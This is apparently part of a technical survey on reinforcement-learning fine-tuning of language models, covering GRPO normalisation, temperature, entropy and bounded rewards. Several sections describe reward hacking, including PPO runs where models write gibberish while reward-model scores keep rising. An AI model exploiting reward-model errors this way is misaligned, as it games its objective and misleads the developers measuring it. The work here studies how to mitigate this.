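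GRPO's division by each prompt's reward spread may not be the main reason that prompts whose answers score alike do harm. Across four tasks, removing these prompts raised the average success rate by 3.7 points for GRPO and 0.8 points for Dr. GRPO, which omits the division. That gap fits the division being the main cause, but removing them raised PPO's success rate by 6.9 points, and PPO does not divide this way either. *RAGEN-2* attributes the harm to the KL and entropy terms in the loss, which remain at full strength when differences in reward are small. Those terms can dominate on these prompts unless the method divides as GRPO does, in which case noise in the rewards can dominate instead.

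### Overconfident forecasts

The division can also change which answer is best when the reward depends on chance. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to forecast the probability of an event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had assigned to the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest when the forecast equals the true probability.

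Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and a group contains two forecasts, 70% and 80%. If the event happens, the 80% forecast scores higher by 0.13. If it doesn't, the 70% forecast scores higher by 0.41. The 70% forecast scores higher on average, because 0.3 × 0.41 is greater than 0.7 × 0.13. GRPO's division turns the two scores into +1 and −1, so the gap is 2 in both cases. The 80% forecast now has the higher average, because it scores higher 70% of the time and the gaps are equal. The same reasoning favours 90% over 80%, and so on up to the limit.

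In a synthetic test with 20 kinds of event, GRPO pushed forecasts towards the most extreme values allowed, 1% and 99%. Its calibration error, the average gap between the forecasts and how often the events happened, was 0.239. The error was 0.002 for both RLOO and GRPO without division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and 0.005 for PPO.

Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell, using results from real CRISPR experiments. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy was almost the same, at 67% and 68%, so a developer tracking only accuracy would have missed the problem. The test may exaggerate how poorly GRPO would do in careful use, because GRPO's validation reward began to fall early in training and Bereket and Leskovec deliberately evaluated a late checkpoint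 to see the effect of continued training.

This problem concerns the trained model's forecasts, not the calibration of a reward model, but the same mechanism could affect any task where the reward for an answer depends partly on luck. Suppose an answer usually scores slightly higher than the others in its group but occasionally scores much lower. If the same luck affects the whole group, GRPO would reinforce that answer more than its average reward justifies.

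### Fractional rewards

Right-or-wrong rewards limit how much dividing by the group's standard deviation can amplify a difference in reward. In groups of eight with at least one right and one wrong answer, the largest possible standard deviation is 1.51 times the smallest. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this limit disappears when rewards can be fractions.

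They trained models to recommend films, books and music, using requests on Reddit and the replies. One possible reward for a recommended title is the share of people replying who suggested it. If only one of 40 people suggested a film, recommending it earns 0.025. But if it is the only successful recommendation in its group, the division gives it the same advantage as a film that all 40 people suggested, so one person's opinion can count 40 times as much as it should.

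A run with this reward on Llama-3.2-3B diverged after about 850 steps, with its KL divergence from the reference policy rising from 0.6 to 47. A run on Qwen3.5-2B, with an added control on list length, trained normally and performed about as well as one with a 0-or-1 reward. Li, Jiang and colleagues therefore call the amplification a worst case. Because the two runs differed in both model and length control, they don't show which change prevented the divergence.

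### When the division helps or makes no difference

The same recommendation experiments provide some of the best evidence for dividing by the group's spread. On Qwen3.5-2B, using each group's spread instead of the whole batch's raised recall (the share of people's suggestions that the model found) by 0.69 points with the 0-or-1 reward, and by 0.58 points even with the fractional reward that had caused the divergence elsewhere. Larger models did not show this benefit with the 0-or-1 reward. Li, Jiang and colleagues also compared the two divisors in ten settings using an older reward, which checked each list against one person's reply. Dividing by the group's spread was better in six settings and worse in four, and the difference was never more than about 1.2 points.

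Li, Zhang and colleagues found that dividing by the standard deviation had little effect for mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards. These rewards have no noise to amplify, and the standard deviation varies little between groups that contain both right and wrong answers. This may explain why work on reasoning still uses the division, while it causes problems in work that uses reward models.

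*RAGEN-2* compares GRPO, which divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, with Dr. GRPO, which does not. On FrozenLake, a navigation task with slippery ground, GRPO reached a success rate of 70.9% and Dr. GRPO reached 23.2%. On the other three tasks, the two methods were within a point of each other. Rewards on FrozenLake are right-or-wrong and the model rarely succeeds at first, so the extra weight that the division gives to hard prompts might well help. But Dr. GRPO also changes how the loss treats answers of different lengths, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the division.

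The division also makes little difference when the advantages are already wrong for another reason. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that depend on the other answers in the group, such as a bonus for being different. If two answers differ, both earn the bonus, so subtracting their mean removes it. A bonus of any size then gives the model no incentive to vary its answers.

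Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to reproduce how people in different countries answer opinion surveys. With two sampled answers per question, the model trained with GRPO settled on the majority answer. Its squared error was 0.508 when GRPO divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and 0.491 when it didn't, compared with 0.197 for the untrained model. With four answers, the error was 0.207 with the division and 0.181 without it. Their own method, which credits each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward, reached 0.081 with two answers and 0.074 with four.

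These results are consistent with the large gain in variety in the earlier table, because those runs used eight answers per prompt, and with larger groups some of the bonus remains after the subtraction. For a simple bonus based on comparing pairs of answers, Gao and colleagues calculate that the share remaining is zero with two answers, a third with four and three-sevenths with eight.

### What libraries and developers use

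The TRL defaults for GRPO described earlier divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards but apply no KL penalty, so the division mainly changes how much each prompt counts. The effective KL coefficient varies between prompts only if a developer turns the penalty on.

Large open projects differ in how they handle the division. DAPO, an open-source training system from 2025, keeps it and replaces groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. Li, Jiang and colleagues list the 2025 report on Mistral's Magistral reasoning models among works that scale advantages by the spread of the batch. Li, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, dropped the division from their final method.

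The name "GRPO" is ambiguous. Most papers use it for the version with the division, but Gao and colleagues use it for the version without and treat the division as optional.

### Adding several rewards together

Developers often combine several rewards, such as one for correctness and another for style. In a plain sum, the reward with the larger spread dominates. Suppose correctness is scored 0 or 1 and has a standard deviation of 0.5, while an unrelated style score has a standard deviation of 3. Style then accounts for 97% of the variance of the sum. GRPO divides the sum by its standard deviation within the group, which leaves style's share of the variance unchanged.

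The division can also turn a minor reward into the main one. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and tidy formatting earns an extra 0.1. If all eight answers to a hard prompt are wrong and only one is tidy, the tidy one gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single right answer would get in a group with uniform formatting. Without the division, the tidy answer's advantage would be a tenth of the right answer's. A model trained on many hard prompts may therefore learn a lot about formatting before it learns to solve them.

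Normalising rewards before adding them gives each equal weight, but it amplifies noise in any reward that hardly varies. Li, Zhang and colleagues compared this approach with multiplying quality by diversity. Adding the normalised rewards gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 53.2% and 5.23 distinct answers, while multiplying gave 55.2% and 5.49. On Arena-Hard, adding did slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error.

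Li, Zhang and colleagues chose to multiply quality by diversity because a product needs no weights. Doubling the quality score doubles the whole product, so it doesn't change the balance between quality and diversity. Adding a constant to the quality score does change that balance. If a reward model scores two answers at −2 and their diversity scores are 0.5 and 1, the products are −1 and −2. The more unusual answer then does worse, which is the opposite of what the developer wanted.

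Even carefully weighted rewards can conflict. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied image generators in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*. When they optimised only a score for how well an image matched its prompt, that score rose by 7.3% over 400 steps, while two measures of human preference fell by 2.8% and 4.4%. They argue that a weighted sum of rewards can still cause hacking because it sets the same target for every prompt, although some prompts allow much higher scores than others. A constant target drops out of the gradient, so it cannot be the cause. More plausibly, training keeps trying to raise a prompt's reward after its images are as good as they can get, when the only way left to raise it is to exploit the reward models' errors.

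One alternative compares each image with the best trade-offs found for the same prompt, which are the images that no other image matches or beats on every reward. Human judges preferred its results nearly 80% of the time.

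## How does sampling temperature differ from reward temperature?

Sampling temperature controls how strongly a model favours answers to which it already assigns high probability, while reward temperature, β, controls how strongly training favours answers with high rewards. Setting either one very low usually makes a model's answers less varied, but the answers it ends up giving may differ between the two cases.

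### Likely answers and rewarded answers

Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Applied to whole answers, this gives the power distribution, π(y)^(1/T) / Z. Reward training aims for π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Suppose a model can give four answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Reward | Original model | Power distribution, T = 0.5 | Reward training, β = 0.5 |
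|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50.0% | 68.5% | 8.9% |
| B | 1 | 30.0% | 24.7% | 39.6% |
| C | 0 | 15.0% | 6.2% | 2.7% |
| D | 2 | 5.0% | 0.7% | 48.8% |

The low sampling temperature favours A because the model was already most likely to produce it, even though A is worthless. Reward training instead favours D, the best answer, although it was the rarest at the start.

The two formulas agree when the reward is the logarithm of the model's own probability for the answer, which is the reward used in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026). The best policy is then the power distribution with 1/T = 1 + 1/β, so a T of 0.5 corresponds to a β of 1. Sampling at a low temperature therefore acts like rewarding the model for confidence, and it improves true quality only if the model tends to be more confident in better answers.

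In practice, software applies the temperature to one token at a time, which gives a different result from applying it to whole answers. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) shows this with an example, which I adapt slightly here. A model gives one answer 44% of the time and two others 28% each, and those two begin with the same token. At T = 0.5, the power distribution raises the top answer to 55%. Token-by-token sampling lowers it to 38%, because the token that begins the other two answers has a total probability of 56%, and the low temperature raises that further.

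### Temperature during training

During training, sampling temperature also affects which answers, called rollouts, the model writes for scoring. Training can't directly reinforce an answer that never appears among the rollouts, however high its reward would be. In the four-answer example, D appears in 5% of groups of eight rollouts at T = 0.5, about 34% at T = 1, and 64% at T = 2.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that a model learned a new action only after training included enough groups in which that action succeeded. The required number could be calculated in advance, and it held across learning rates, optimisers and model sizes. Rollout temperature affects which actions are sampled during training, so it can change what a model learns. *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025) points out that temperature at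 deployment only changes the probabilities of a model that has finished learning.

A high rollout temperature is a crude way to explore because it randomises each token separately. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that this doesn't systematically lead a model to try structurally different approaches. It can also spoil otherwise correct answers.

No single temperature seems to suit all rollouts. For GRPO runs at temperatures of 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) calculates the temperature at which the model would have been most likely to write each answer. Most of these values were well below 1.5 in the run at 1.5, and well above 0.9 in the run at 0.9. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) reports better reasoning and more stable training when a model learned to choose its own temperature as it wrote, using the same reward.

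### Falling entropy and rising reward

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability. It is zero when the model is certain of its next token and rises as more tokens become plausible. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy falls sharply early in training unless developers intervene, and that performance levels off as it runs out. They fitted a simple curve, in which R is performance on a benchmark and H is entropy:

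R = −a · e^H + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. Performance can then never exceed b − a, its value when entropy reaches zero.

Cui and colleagues tested 11 models from four families with no KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain. A linear relationship between entropy and gain would have given 73%, so these figures provide little evidence on whether the relationship is exponential.

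Their explanation for the fall is that, for a small update,

change in entropy ≈ −Cov(log π(y), A(y))

up to a factor for the step size, where A is the advantage. Entropy falls when likely choices have high advantages and rises when unlikely ones do. During training the covariance was mostly positive. Cui and colleagues therefore restrict updates to the tokens that contribute most to it. verl's *Recipe* (2025), their guide to using the method, reports that one version kept entropy more than ten times higher than ordinary GRPO. It raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 45.8 to 52.2 for one with 32 billion.

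Reward can rise without any loss of entropy, although Cui and colleagues describe performance as "traded from" entropy. In the four-answer example, training with β = 2 raises the average reward from 0.40 to 0.60 and entropy over the answers from 1.14 to 1.22 nats, because B and D gain probability at A's expense. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves that entropy rises before it falls whenever the better strategies have too little probability at the start, as B and D do here. Liu also generalises Cui's curve to b − R ≈ a · e^(H/κ), where κ depends on how many strategies are nearly as good as the best one and equals 1 in Cui's version.

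Experiments also cast doubt on a trade-off between entropy and accuracy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Accuracy on a mathematics competition kept rising and ended higher than without the bonus. Across benchmarks, the correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 for coding to 0.63 for following instructions. However, lower entropy was associated with overconfidence, as the trained models became more confident in both right and wrong answers.

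Entropy can also fall without improving performance. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny model to find paths through a network. Its answers kept losing variety even after it reached 100% accuracy on the training problems. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models random rewards. Entropy fell, although the covariance formula predicts no change in that case. They attribute the fall to the clipping of updates, which the formula leaves out, and they found that lower entropy did not by itself improve performance.

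High entropy doesn't guarantee good performance either. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) varied the clipping limits in GRPO and found that mathematical reasoning got worse both when entropy collapsed and when it grew out of control. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes runs whose entropy stayed high while accuracy swung up and down.

### Restoring variety at deployment

Raising the sampling temperature of a trained model seems an easy way to restore lost variety. If it applied to whole answers, it would turn the best policy into

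π_ref(y)^(1/T) · exp(r(y)/(βT)) / Z

A sampling temperature of 2 would halve the reward strength, as intended, but it would also flatten the original model's probabilities, making gibberish more likely relative to real words.

Reversing the effect of training can require a very high sampling temperature. Suppose 80% of people prefer one answer to another, and the reference policy finds them equally likely. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward gap of 1.39. At β = 0.1, the trained model prefers the popular answer by about a million to one (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*). Restoring the 80/20 split would take a sampling temperature of 10.

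Ordinary text becomes incoherent long before that. Suppose that at each step a model assigns 99.9% probability to one sensible token and divides the other 0.1% equally among a thousand nonsensical ones. The chance of a nonsensical token rises to 1% at T = 1.2 and 5% at T = 1.4. The chance of writing 100 tokens without one falls from 90% at T = 1 to 37% at T = 1.2 and less than 1% at T = 1.4. Real models often have several sensible choices, but small errors still accumulate over a long answer.

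Slocum and colleagues saw this with a model trained by DPO, which learns directly from preference pairs. When asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor, the model kept reusing the same name and family relationship. Sampling at T = 1.4 made the stories more varied, but many contained non-words. On mathematics problems, sampling at T = 1.2 gave poor results in nearly every test.

Slocum and colleagues found that on the hardest problems, higher-temperature runs did worse with a single attempt but pulled ahead as the number of attempts grew. On easy and medium problems, T = 1 gave the best results. The gain on the hardest problems is useful if a program can pick out the correct answer, but not if a user sees only one answer.

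### Splitting the KL penalty

Slocum and colleagues propose restoring variety during training instead. The KL divergence is the difference between two terms:

KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is high when the trained model writes answers that the reference policy finds unlikely. The entropy H(π) is high when the trained model's answers are varied. The usual penalty gives both terms the weight β, so a developer can't ask for more variety without also asking for answers closer to the reference policy's. Slocum and colleagues give entropy its own weight, α:

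E[r] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

The best policy is then π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α) / Z. This is the ordinary best policy sampled at a temperature of α/β, with the temperature applied to whole answers. In the four-answer example, keeping β at 0.5 and setting α to 1 gives D 39% and B 35%. Doubling both weights, which is the same as doubling β, gives D 20% and B 44%, because the stronger cross-entropy term favours answers that were already common.

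If the answers are equally likely under the reference policy, setting α to 1 reproduces the split in people's preferences, so the 80/20 example stays at 80/20. This works only if the reward is on the Bradley–Terry scale. Doubling the scores would change the split to 94/6. Reproducing the split may also be undesirable, since some disagreement between raters is error. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the chat data they used, and that much of this is probably noise. They got the best results with α between β and 1.

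They compared their method with DPO at various token temperatures, using three measures of quality and three of diversity. Their method gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity in all nine pairings of these measures. It did better in only six when compared with sampling methods that discard unlikely tokens, which need no retraining. On the hardest school mathematics problems, with 128 attempts at each, it beat ordinary DPO by 10% and DPO at a raised temperature by 4%, so raising the temperature alone accounted for more than half of the gain.

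The formula doesn't fully explain why the method produces so little nonsense. If each token were independent of the others, applying a temperature to whole answers would be the same as applying it token by token, and nonsense would build up in the same way. Yet the model's answers were mostly intelligible even when α was 11 times β. This is probably because training compared only ordinary answers, so it never pushed the model to make gibberish more probable, as the exact optimum would require.

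### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen the base model?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or mainly "sharpens" it, raising the probability of solutions it could already find. The dispute is partly about what sharpening means. In the four-answer example, training raises the probability of D from 5% to 49% without adding a new answer, so in the broad sense it only sharpens the model. But the power distribution, which is sharpening in the narrow sense, makes D less likely.

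The evidence for sharpening in the broad sense is strong. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) recounts a 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues that base models overtake their trained versions when both get hundreds of attempts per problem, and that the base models solve nearly every problem the trained models do. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small model got 29 school mathematics problems right only after training, but the untrained model solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts.

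However, allowing many attempts can overstate the base model's ability. Answers in the AIME, a competition often used in such tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. A model that succeeds once in 64 attempts is also much less useful than one that succeeds every time, even if both count as solving the problem.

Liu offers an explanation for why base models catch up. Suppose three-quarters of problems need algebra and the rest need geometry, and a model tries algebra 60% of the time and geometry otherwise. If the right method always works, the model solves 55% of problems on one attempt and 99.5% within eight. If training raises its use of algebra to 90%, it solves 70% on one attempt but only 89% within eight. Liu proves that when each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in single-attempt accuracy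 makes the model worse at some problem. But the proof assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it doesn't rule out training producing a new one.

Evidence for the narrower claim that sharpening alone can replace a reward is mixed. Karan and Du approximated the power distribution by repeatedly rewriting the end of an answer and usually keeping the more probable version. Without any training, this nearly matched GRPO on mathematics problems and beat it on coding problems, with more varied answers. But in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) trained models to match the power distribution more closely than such samplers do. The gains were noisy and limited to certain models and tasks. They conclude that the samplers help by finding likely answers rather than by reproducing the power distribution.

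*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* compares rewarding correct answers with rewarding answers that the base model found likely. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the best checkpoints from the two methods scored similarly on a mathematics benchmark, at 66.8% and 63.5%. By the end of training, the model rewarded for correct answers scored 66.9%, while the one rewarded for likely answers scored only 19.6%. It had learned to write answers that were too short, because each extra token can only lower an answer's total probability. When the researchers fixed the length used to calculate the reward, its final score was 60.0%.

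On harder competition problems, a 4-billion-parameter model did worse with sampling from the power distribution than with ordinary sampling. Training on correct answers, by contrast, also improved the chance of success over several attempts. These models had already been trained to follow instructions, unlike two of the three that Karan and Du used, which may explain some of the disagreement with their results.

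A model's training before reinforcement learning also seems to matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model improved accuracy both with one attempt and with 32. When the model had first been trained on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mostly improved accuracy with one attempt. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) likewise found that longer supervised training made entropy collapse more severely under GRPO. The models still solved most of the same problems given enough attempts, but they produced correct solutions less often.

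## Do bounded rewards reduce hacking during training?

Bounded rewards can reduce hacking during training, and in some PPO runs the model ends up useful with a bounded reward but writes gibberish without one. Bounded rewards mostly keep a run from getting worse after its best point, and do much less to improve that best point. They also can't correct errors the reward model makes below the bound.

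*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested capping rewards to stop an agent from pursuing unlikely strategies with enormous payoffs. It also described a hack that a cap can't prevent, in which a cleaning robot closes its eyes to avoid seeing dirt.

### Four ways to bound a reward

Clipping replaces any score beyond a limit c with the limit itself:

r′ = min(max(r, −c), c)

Min–max scaling uses the lowest and highest scores seen so far to squeeze every score into the range from 0 to 1:

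r′ = (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

This is a straight line, so it doesn't flatten at the top. Two other methods use a curve that does. Both start from the centred reward r − r_ref, where r_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, take the logarithm of its sigmoid:

r′ = log σ(r − r_ref)

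Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the sigmoid itself:

r′ = σ(r − r_ref)

Preference as Reward is named for its reward, σ(r − r_ref), which is the Bradley–Terry probability that a person prefers the answer to the reference answer. By default, the method averages this reward over ten reference answers, but using one worked about as well.

| Centred reward | Clipped at −2 and 2 | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
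|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −2 | −4.02 | 0.02 |
| −2 | −2 | −2.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.13 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.02 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 2 | −0.002 | 0.998 |

The sigmoid and log-sigmoid have nearly the same shape at high rewards, where raising the input from 4 to 6 adds only about 0.016 to either output. At low rewards, the log-sigmoid has no lower bound, so its output keeps falling as an answer gets worse, while the sigmoid flattens out and gives bad and terrible answers almost the same reward.

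Centring is essential for both curves. A reward model learns only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so its scores can be much higher on one prompt than on another even when the answers are no better. If ordinary answers to a prompt score 5, an uncentred sigmoid is almost flat at that score from the start, so the language model learns little from that prompt. Fu and colleagues got higher win rates from centred curves than from uncentred ones. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues found that the log-sigmoid without centring did worse than the raw reward. Centring the raw reward without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as the formula for the best policy predicts.

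### Why a bound might help

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues derive the log-sigmoid from the Bayesian reading of RLHF. They count an answer as good if a person would prefer it to the reference answer. The reward is the log probability that the answer is good, log σ(r − r_ref), just as the earlier example used the log probability that text is inoffensive.

In their example, one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. At β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about ten, although few people would notice the difference between the answers and the reward model probably can't measure it. With the log-sigmoid, the factor is 1.01.

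Fu and colleagues instead emphasise the effect on PPO's critic, which learns by minimising its squared error. Very large rewards produce very large errors and make the critic's predictions unstable. The policy's updates then become unreliable too, because the advantages depend on those predictions. In their runs, the critic's loss was much steadier with the sigmoid than with the raw reward.

They also prove that the variance of the total future reward can't exceed 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the factor by which PPO discounts later rewards. They use a γ of 0.999, so the limit is a million, which is too high to explain much. A much lower limit follows if we ignore the KL penalty. The only reward is then a number between 0 and 1 at the end of the answer, so its variance can't exceed 0.25.

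The size of the reward can't be the whole explanation, because their code normalises the advantages within each batch before updating the policy. This would cancel a constant multiplier but not errors from a badly trained critic. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) provides some support from outside language models. Its agents were trained to recognise digits, explore rooms and count objects while the network supplying the reward was still learning. A clipped linear reward reduced the effect of that network's noise and made training faster and more stable.

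A bound may also help because high scores are less trustworthy. Fu and colleagues compared the reward model's implied preference probability with how often a separate judge preferred the policy's answers. The two rose together until the implied probability reached about 80%, and then the relationship weakened. An implied probability of 80% corresponds to a centred reward of about 1.4, where the sigmoid's slope is still 64% of its maximum. At 95%, the slope is 19% of its maximum. So the sigmoid reduces the incentive to reach the unreliable range but doesn't remove it.

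### The experiment on Gemma2-2B

Fu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, on the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They trained a reward model on the same data, and it picked the preferred answer about 70% of the time. They then ran PPO on the fine-tuned model for one pass through about 33,000 prompts, with a KL coefficient of only 0.005. DeepSeek-V3 compared the resulting answers with the fine-tuned model's, judging each pair in both orders.

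The table gives results after that one pass. A win rate of 50% means no change from the starting model. MT-Bench is a separate test scored out of 10.

| Reward | Win rate (length-controlled) | Answer length (start = 1) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 1.0 | 4.56 |
| Unshaped | 0.1% | 2.2 | 1.93 |
| Standardised | 0.03% | 3.5 | 1.51 |
| Clipped to a moving range | 0% | 3.4 | 1.26 |
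| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1.7 | 4.82 |
| Min–max | 67.0% | 1.3 | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 1.3 | 5.06 |

A win rate near zero means the model had stopped giving usable answers. When asked for slides on computer chips in aerospace, the model trained on unshaped rewards strung together technical and celestial words without forming a sensible sentence, even though the reward model's score was still rising.

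Three methods changed the reward model instead of reshaping its score. Averaging the weights of five reward models gave a win rate of 60.7%. Penalising large scores during reward-model training gave a win rate of 0%. A reward model designed to ignore length also gave 0%, and the policy trained with it wrote answers four times as long as the starting model's.

Fu and colleagues also varied the strength of the reward directly. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. Lowering a fixed ceiling on the score had a similar effect. They present both results as evidence for bounded rewards, but the KL result involves no bound and shows only that these runs had been optimising the reward too strongly.

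Bounding the reward was not enough to prevent hacking. One bounded curve, a steeper sigmoid shifted three points to the right, rose very slowly at first and then abruptly. The model trained with it learned slowly at first and hacked the reward later. This curve is steepest at a centred reward of 3, where the implied preference is 95%, so the incentive to raise the reward further was strongest where the reward model was least reliable.

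The sigmoid's advantage over min–max grew with longer training. During a second pass through the data, the win rates for min–max and the averaged reward model declined, while the sigmoid's stayed comparatively high. Fu and colleagues conclude only that the sigmoid delays hacking, not that it prevents it. In the abstract of an earlier workshop version of *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, the sigmoid led every competing method by at least 5 percentage points. In the latest version, it leads min–max by 3.8 points.

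### Why did clipping to a moving range fail?

The clipping in this experiment cut off scores more than one standard deviation from their running average, which moves as the policy changes. Suppose scores start with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the cap is 1. If training raises the average to 0.8 and the standard deviation stays the same, the cap rises to 1.8, and a trick that scores 1.8 now gets a higher reward than an honest answer that scores 1. The policy can keep raising its score as long as the cap rises too. Fu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the success of their fixed ceilings.

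Standardising, which subtracts the running average and divides by the running standard deviation, also failed. Like min–max scaling, it subtracts one number from the score and divides by another, so neither method flattens the reward at the top. They differ mainly in the divisor. Min–max scaling divides by the gap between the lowest and highest scores, which is about eight standard deviations for 33,000 scores from a normal distribution. It therefore makes the reward about eight times smaller relative to the KL penalty than standardising does.

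If the scores had a standard deviation of 2, the KL coefficient in the original units would be 0.01 with standardising and about 0.08 with min–max. This difference is close to the increase from 0.01 to 0.1 that improved the win rate in the KL sweep. Min–max also restrains hacking, because a hack with a record score widens the range and shrinks every later reward. On this evidence, much of the benefit came from weakening the reward and not from the shape of the curve.

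### Other models and algorithms

Fu and colleagues then compared the sigmoid with unshaped rewards on four models, with prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data and with GPT-5-nano as the judge. They used PPO, GRPO and A2C, a simpler algorithm that has a critic but doesn't clip its updates. The percentages below are win rates against each starting model.

| Model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
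| Gemma2-2B | Unshaped declined late; sigmoid kept improving | Unshaped fell to 40%; sigmoid stayed near 74% | Both stable, with slight hacking late on |
| Gemma2-9B | Unshaped fell to 0%; sigmoid stable | Unshaped fell to 0%; sigmoid improved modestly | Both hacked slightly late on |
| Llama3.1-8B | Unshaped collapsed; sigmoid stayed above 60% | Both stable | Unshaped fell from 68% to 52%; sigmoid ended near 62% |
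| Qwen3-4B | Both improved gradually | Both stable, with little improvement | Unshaped reached 84%; sigmoid reached 81% |

With a critic, the unshaped reward led to a decline or collapse in five of eight combinations, and the sigmoid prevented all five. With GRPO, the sigmoid made hacking on Llama3.1-8B milder but did not stop it. On Qwen3-4B, the sigmoid brought no clear benefit with any of the algorithms, and with GRPO it ended slightly worse than the unshaped reward. Fu and colleagues suspect that this model's earlier training on reasoning made it less sensitive to the shape of the reward.

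They attribute the smaller effect under GRPO to its having no critic to stabilise. Another reason is probably that GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which restores the differences that the sigmoid shrank. Suppose five answers have centred rewards of 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5. Their sigmoids all lie between 0.95 and 0.99, so without the division the best answer's advantage would be only 0.016. With it, the advantage is 1.08, compared with 1.41 for the raw scores. Once the sigmoid levels off, the KL penalty outweighs further reward gains in PPO, but GRPO's restored advantages can still outweigh the penalty.

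Fu and colleagues also trained each model with DPO, which needs no reward model and often did as well or better. On Llama3.1-8B, DPO reached about 74%, well above the sigmoid's 62% with GRPO, and beat both versions of A2C. On Gemma2-9B, it beat both A2C and GRPO. But on Gemma2-2B, the sigmoid with PPO beat DPO. To check the judge, GPT-5-nano, two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of answers from that run. They preferred the trained model's answers 70% and 71.5% of the time, versus 68.5% for the judge.

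The most important limitation is that the sigmoid did little to improve each run's best checkpoint. A developer who tests often and stops at the right time could get most of the same quality from an unshaped reward. With the sigmoid, the right time to stop lasts longer and is easier to recognise, because the reward levels off while the win rate is still high. This is useful since judging every checkpoint takes extra work, while the reward is already measured during training.

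There are still few independent comparisons. *GEOALIGN* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) used Preference as Reward as a baseline when training Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Its own method, which replaces answers whose internal representations point in an unusual direction, performed better and made training more stable.

### Is a bound only weaker optimisation?

A bound may reduce hacking simply because it makes the reward smaller, in which case raising β or stopping earlier would have the same effect. The KL sweep and the success of min–max scaling support this explanation. A proper test would compare bounded and unbounded rewards after adjusting for how far each moves the model.

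Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compared raw and log-sigmoid rewards by using PPO to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with a range of KL coefficients for each kind of reward. The log-sigmoid's reference score was the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on the prompt for helpfulness, and the score of a stock refusal for harmlessness. The log-sigmoid needed a smaller coefficient to reach the same KL divergence. For helpfulness, the coefficients ranged from 0.02 to 0.14 with the log-sigmoid and from 0.09 to 0.29 with the raw reward.

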